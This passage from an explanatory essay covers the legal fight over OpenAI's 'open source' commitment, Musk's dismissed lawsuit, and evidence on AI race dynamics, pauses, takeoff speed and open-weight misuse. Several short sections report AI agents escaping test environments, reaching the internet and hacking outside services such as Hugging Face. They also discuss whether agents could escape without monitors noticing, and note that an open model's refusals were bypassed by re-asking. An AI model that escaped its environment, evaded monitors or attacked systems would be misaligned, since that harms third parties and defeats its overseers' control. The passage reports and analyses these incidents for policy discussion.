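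The amendment is some evidence that the old clause limited what OpenAI could keep private. If "when applicable" had already let OpenAI keep any program private for any reason, it would not have needed to remove "open source". But lawyers often rewrite a whole clause when they change part of it, so the removal doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI thought the old clause forbade what OpenAI was about to do.

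The petitioners call the change "an illegal diversion of its charitable assets". The original certificate "irrevocably dedicated" OpenAI's property to the purposes in its third article. They argue that OpenAI therefore could not use donations received before the amendment, or technology built with them, for a different purpose. They concede that there are reasons to worry about open-source AI, but claim that OpenAI made the change to increase profits.

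This argument is strongest if open-sourcing was one of the purposes. But the certificate uses the words "specific purpose" for funding AI research, development and distribution, and mentions open source in the next sentence. A court could reasonably see open-sourcing as one way OpenAI meant to serve its purpose, and a charity usually has more freedom to change its methods than its aims. The petitioners were requesting an investigation, and their claim that the change was illegal is their opinion.

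Other opponents of OpenAI's restructuring didn't rely on the clause. *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025) asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep OpenAI under its non-profit's control. The signatories include former OpenAI employees, law professors and Nobel laureates. They list six safeguards that they think the restructuring would endanger, such as the cap on investors' profits and the promise to stop competing with a safer project that was ahead. Open source is not among the six. The signatories took OpenAI's purpose from the 2020 text, which suited their argument because it is broader and says more about humanity.

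In a note, Hedley and colleagues explain when a court may look beyond the words of such a document. Delaware judges follow the plain meaning unless the text is ambiguous, while California judges may consider outside evidence if it supports a meaning the words could reasonably have. "When applicable" is probably vague enough for courts in either state to consider outside evidence. But the most useful evidence would be what the founders told one another when they adopted the clause, and a blogger's interpretation of a magazine interview would be much less useful.

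### What Musk claimed

Musk first sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in California state court in February 2024. Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns* explains that he later dropped that case and filed a new one in federal court in August, claiming among other things that OpenAI's leaders had "assiduously manipulated" him into giving money. He then added Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, as a defendant.

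According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said Musk claimed to have attached two basic terms to his donations, "that OpenAI be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit". She called the evidence unclear.

OpenAI had already answered the point about open source on 5 March 2024, days after the first lawsuit, by publishing the "Yup" email.

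The email is a strong reply to Musk in particular, because he claimed to have given money on the condition that OpenAI would be open source, and the email shows that he had accepted a plan to become less open. The registration form strengthens the reply, because it gives 7 January 2016 as the date OpenAI first received any assets, five days after Musk wrote "Yup". He had promised support earlier, and a one-word reply is not much of an agreement, but he can't easily say that he learned of the plan only after he had given money.

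The email is a much weaker reply to people other than Musk, because researchers who joined OpenAI for its openness and members of the public who had read Altman's interview could not see it until 2024. Musk's private knowledge doesn't settle what OpenAI had told them, and the critiques are better evidence of that.

OpenAI's lawyers also cross-examined Musk about the email when he testified in spring 2026. The email is better evidence of what he accepted than his testimony, because anyone's memory of a one-word reply is unlikely to be reliable after ten years.

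Gonzalez Rogers twice declined to decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for a particular charitable purpose. In December 2024 Musk asked her to stop OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. She refused in 2025 because the question "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She also noted evidence that Musk himself had considered making OpenAI a for-profit company. After a hearing in January 2026, she refused OpenAI's request to reject Musk's claims without a trial, in an order published by FindLaw (2026). Those claims were breach of charitable trust, two kinds of fraud, and unjust enrichment. Her refusal meant that there was enough evidence for a trial, but it did not decide whether Musk was right.

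The trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was mostly about money and control. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations had not come with a commitment to stay a non-profit, and that he had wanted a for-profit company himself, as long as he controlled it. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he asked the court to make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its non-profit arm, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the restructuring. The court could have granted all of this without making OpenAI publish any code or open its models.

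### A verdict about dates

A nine-member jury in Oakland found unanimously on 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected it, but she adopted it at once and dismissed the claims. Gold and Delouya quote her as saying that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot.

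American law gives people a limited time to sue after a harm occurs or after they should have known about it. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* gives the limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the resulting cut-off dates as August 2021 for breach of charitable trust, August 2022 for unjust enrichment and November 2021 for a third claim. The first two dates are counted back from August 2024, when Musk filed the federal lawsuit. The third is three years before he amended it in November 2024, so it probably applies to the claim against Microsoft.

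Musk said he understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. OpenAI replied that someone who had been so close to it should have known much earlier, and the jury agreed. The complaint about open source was especially vulnerable to this argument because OpenAI had announced in 2018 that it expected to publish less, had removed "open source" from its certificate in April 2020, and had started selling access to GPT-3 that summer without releasing its weights. All of this was more than a year before the earliest cut-off date.

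The verdict therefore leaves the meaning of "open" undecided. The jury did not have to consider whether OpenAI had promised to release its code, whether "when applicable" allowed it to stop, or whether Musk had agreed. Both sides have claimed more than the jury decided. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but a person can sue too late and still have honest motives. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quotes Musk as saying, correctly, that nobody had ruled on the merits. He also said there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, although nobody had ruled on that claim.

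Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it is unclear whether he has. His company xAI gave notice of an appeal against OpenAI in July 2026, but that appeal concerns a separate lawsuit over trade secrets, as Blumberg explains in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*. If Musk does appeal, he will first have to overturn the finding that he sued too late, and a court would consider what OpenAI had promised only if he succeeded.

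## How have the critics' predictions fared?

The critics' case against OpenAI's promise depended on assumptions about how AI would develop, and by the end of 2026 there was evidence on several of them. The race has become about as close as Bostrom feared, though laboratories have managed short pauses. Progress has been fast, but much steadier than in Alexander's hard takeoff scenario. Openness is harder to blame for the close race, because the race tightened after OpenAI had stopped releasing its best models.

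### How close is the race?

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the leading language model for about a year, and no model has led for nearly as long since. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that GPT-4 lost the lead on this index in February 2024 to Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI researchers. The lead has changed 17 times since then, and the median leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks.

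This count makes the race look somewhat closer than it is, because it includes times when a laboratory broke its own record. Epoch AI lists o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro as successive record-holders from September 2024. Google made Gemini and OpenAI made the other four, so OpenAI replaced its own model in two of those four changes.

Bostrom was more concerned with how soon a careless developer could catch up. In his example, the leader has a working AI on 1 January and needs until 1 July to make it safe. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A rival four months behind would have its own AI on 1 May, two months before the leader's controls were ready. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.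 A rival seven months behind would have its AI on 1 August, a month after the leader's controls were ready.

The four-month figure may understate the gap. Epoch also puts the gap at eight ECI points, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, models OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, eight points is nearly seven months of progress. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* notes that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

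So the lag is close to Bostrom's six months, either slightly more or slightly less depending on the measure. But six months was only an illustration, and nobody knows how long it would take to make a superintelligence safe. Release dates are also an imperfect measure of a laboratory's lead, since it may have a better model it has not released. Still, the lead of a year or more that Bostrom hoped for is gone, at least among models the public can use.

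### Can a leader still pause?

Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work in the ten months after February 2026, despite Bostrom's view that developers in a close race would lose too much by stopping. That view had seemed to gain strong support in February, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally.

| Laboratory | What it stopped | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
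| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Some training, with its largest planned runs on hold for longer | Two weeks | Its models had broken out of a test and hacked other companies |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | The start of training for its next leading model | At least six weeks | To improve security and alignment, with no particular incident behind it |

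OpenAI's first pause followed a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI said tightening its security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The second pause ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

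These two pauses show that a leading laboratory will stop after it has lost control of a model. Bostrom wanted a laboratory to be able to stop before that happened, and Anthropic's delay is a better example of this. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it needed time to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to projects such as alignment, the work of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

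Anthropic did this in a close race. Amodei says the leading American laboratories are usually only months apart, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026). Six weeks is nearly as long as the typical model stays in the lead.

But the delay is only about a quarter as long as the six months in Bostrom's example, and Anthropic gave up less. Bostrom imagined a laboratory holding back from using a working superintelligence, whereas Anthropic postponed the start of a new model and kept selling its existing ones. Smaller experiments also continued and will make up some of the lost time, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January 2027, which would be a harder test.

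Another of Anthropic's measures is closer to what Bostrom had in mind. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) calls the wait experimental. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, which is at most half of Bostrom's six months.

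Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day the delay was announced, according to a Chinese edition of the same article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. A broker had recommended the shares that day and they had joined a major index, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that slowing down helps the laboratories financially, because each new model costs more than the last. If he is right, a short pause harms a leading laboratory less than is assumed in the race models.

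The pauses do not yet amount to the mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh found possible between equal rivals. OpenAI had resumed training about a month before Anthropic's delay began. On the day Amodei announced the delay, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, and warned that without common rules, cautious companies would lose to reckless ones. Competitors who agree to slow down together might also be breaking antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

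Bostrom was therefore too pessimistic if he meant that no laboratory in a close race would pause at all. He may still be right about long pauses, and no laboratory has yet had to try even a short pause with a working superintelligence.

### Has takeoff been hard?

Alexander's example of a hard takeoff was an AI that went from being as intelligent as a cow to proving the Riemann hypothesis in a month. Nothing like that has happened. Progress did speed up, and Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. But since September 2024 the best score has risen at a nearly constant rate.

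UA.News mentions reports that Anthropic's AI Claude has solved the Riemann hypothesis. If mathematicians confirm this, Alexander will have named the right achievement, but Claude will have reached it after years of gradually improving versions rather than in a sudden leap.

A steady approach doesn't rule out a leap later, because Alexander expected the leap to come when AI became good at improving itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, looked at how close that point might be. They describe a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI makes researchers more productive, and more productive researchers find better algorithms. Against this, each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Progress speeds up by itself, with no additional people or computers, only if

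r × u × c > 1

The first term, r, is the percentage improvement in algorithms from 1 per cent more research effort, after allowing for the growing difficulty. The second, u, is the proportional rise in research productivity from one more ECI point. The third, c, is how much the ECI rises as algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues take c to be about 6.5, so doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points.

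They calculate that u has to be at least 15 per cent, which corresponds to an r of about 1. They roughly estimate that u has been 9 per cent since AI coding agents arrived. The product is then about 0.6, so the loop adds to progress but can't yet accelerate it on its own. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms makes researchers about 50 per cent more productive, but they would have to become roughly twice as productive to offset the growing difficulty.

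On this account, recent progress still depends heavily on adding people and machines. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold each year and that the staff of leading laboratories grows two- to threefold. This pattern is much closer to Hibbard's picture of AI in 2016, in which progress required expensive hardware, than to Alexander's example of a programmer who adds a zero.

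The estimate is fragile, though, because it relies on reports of how much AI helps researchers, which range from 1.4 times in a survey of technical workers to about four times in an Anthropic document. Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, that the calibration was "very loose" and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also think that u has been rising. The ECI might not give much warning either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that, in its model, improvements can start to compound before any acceleration is visible. The model also allows rapid progress without any compounding.

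The laboratories' leaders sound more worried than these figures suggest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It says "We are not there yet" about an AI that could design its own successor, but warns that one could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Amodei compares his proposed waiting periods to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

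Anthropic has data that outsiders lack. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, found no figures for how much computing power the laboratories use to run AI for research. Anthropic also gains when investors believe that its product may soon transform the world. Its 14-day wait is slightly better evidence of real concern than its essays, because it had to give something up to wait.

The events of 2026 look most like the combination Alexander passed over, slow takeoff and hard control. After the September incident, OpenAI sent teams of AI agents to test its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped from their restricted environments and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and said it had found no easy way for agents to escape without its monitors detecting them. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several more vulnerabilities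 in OpenAI's systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

Alexander's reader Daniel had predicted something like this when he argued that visible failures in weaker AI would warn everyone. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and those organisations could not have learned from failures it kept secret. Alexander's reply still applies to stronger systems, which may fail in ways the agents of 2026 did not.

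### Has open release enabled serious misuse?

Malicious and amoral people can now download far better AI than anyone had in 2015. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking to see what such people could do with them.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In the first, the models attempted 70 separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the second, the models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

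AISI concluded that the open models' lag in hacking had shrunk to between four and seven months, from six to ten months for most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper. A long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. The open models' safeguards hardly mattered, because when DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, the testers just asked again.

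The gap may have widened since. AISI had warned that open models might not match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. The Decoder reported that in a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, the newer open-weight model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

These tests measure what a model can do under favourable conditions. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The tests also can't measure how many people want to use the models this way, or how much damage such use has done. To attribute an attack to open release, an investigator would have to know which model the attacker used and whether a closed model, or no AI at all, would have worked as well.

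A lack of known misuse would not be very reassuring, because the developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with private copies. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse. Closed models therefore leave more evidence of misuse than open ones, so a simple count of known incidents would make open models look safer than they are.

OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face during the company's own tests, so keeping the weights private did not prevent the attack. OpenAI had not meant to attack anyone. The episode resembles the dangerous mistake by well-meaning people that Alexander feared, except that nobody had downloaded the models.

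The delay before open models catch up can also be useful. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had let selected partners use the model to find and fix flaws before its public release. This supports Alexander's milder suggestion of delaying some results. But a few months is a short time to repair the world's software, and OpenAI argues that attackers can already get a real advantage from models well behind the frontier.

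The evidence so far therefore supports the critics' predictions about capability, but the amount of harm is still unknown. It does not test their greatest fear, because none of these models is a superintelligence.

### How much can openness explain?

OpenAI has kept the weights of its leading models private since GPT-3 in 2020. If its openness had been the main thing keeping rivals close, they should have fallen behind after that. GPT-4 led for a year, which fits that prediction, but rivals then caught up. The lead has since passed between companies that keep the weights of their best models private, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

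The earlier formula shows how little a laboratory may gain by ceasing to publish. If OpenAI had become completely secret in mid-2020, the best open-weight developers would have needed to work at only about 95 per cent of its speed to be four months behind by mid-2026. In reality, they did not have to do all the work themselves, because knowledge kept spreading in other ways.

Other laboratories published some of the most important ideas. In 2017, researchers at Google described the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models. Cunningham and colleagues still take their basic account of how data and computing affect training from a 2022 DeepMind paper. OpenAI's papers on GPT-2 and GPT-3 probably helped its rivals too, by showing that a simple program kept improving as it grew. That finding may have been more useful than code to a company deciding whether to spend heavily on computers.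 This is the strongest argument for blaming OpenAI's early openness, although rivals would eventually have learned much the same from any successful product.

Knowledge also spreads when employees leave. Amodei and his colleagues took what they had learned at OpenAI with them when they left to found Anthropic, regardless of what OpenAI decided about publishing.

Releasing a product can also reveal a good deal to competitors. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* records that an open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4. After OpenAI introduced o1-preview, which works through a problem in steps before answering, the Chinese company DeepSeek took only four months to release a capable open model of the same kind, though it did not fully catch up. OpenAI had kept the weights of both its models private, so openness about weights can't explain the difference in timing.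 Rivals may learn from seeing that something is possible. They can also train a model on the answers of a better one, which is known as distillation and requires access to the product but not to its weights.

Followers still need money for computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. OpenAI's commercial success helped show investors that such spending could be profitable. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, nearly 600 times what donors gave the original OpenAI non-profit. In 2018 Karpathy had worried about Google's greater computing power. By 2026, several companies could afford to compete without copying anybody's code.

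Of the early critics' views, Hoffman's best fits the history since 2020. He thought OpenAI's existence as a competitor mattered more than its openness. This doesn't prove that OpenAI caused the AI race, because Google and Facebook were already investing heavily in AI in 2015, and nobody can say how fast they would have moved without OpenAI.

Alexander's fear of free downloads has also partly come true, but OpenAI is not the main supplier. When OpenAI returned to releasing open weights in August 2025, its larger gpt-oss model scored 140.8 on Epoch's index. Less than two weeks earlier, the Chinese company Alibaba had released an open-weight model that scored 145.8. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days after gpt-oss but kept closed, scored 150. These scores are uncertain by several points, but gpt-oss was clearly not OpenAI's best model. Without gpt-oss, a careless developer could still have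 downloaded a model at least as good.

Alexander's proposals have changed accordingly. Plan A relies on tracking AI chips more than on keeping research secret, so it could slow a careless developer even if that research were already public.
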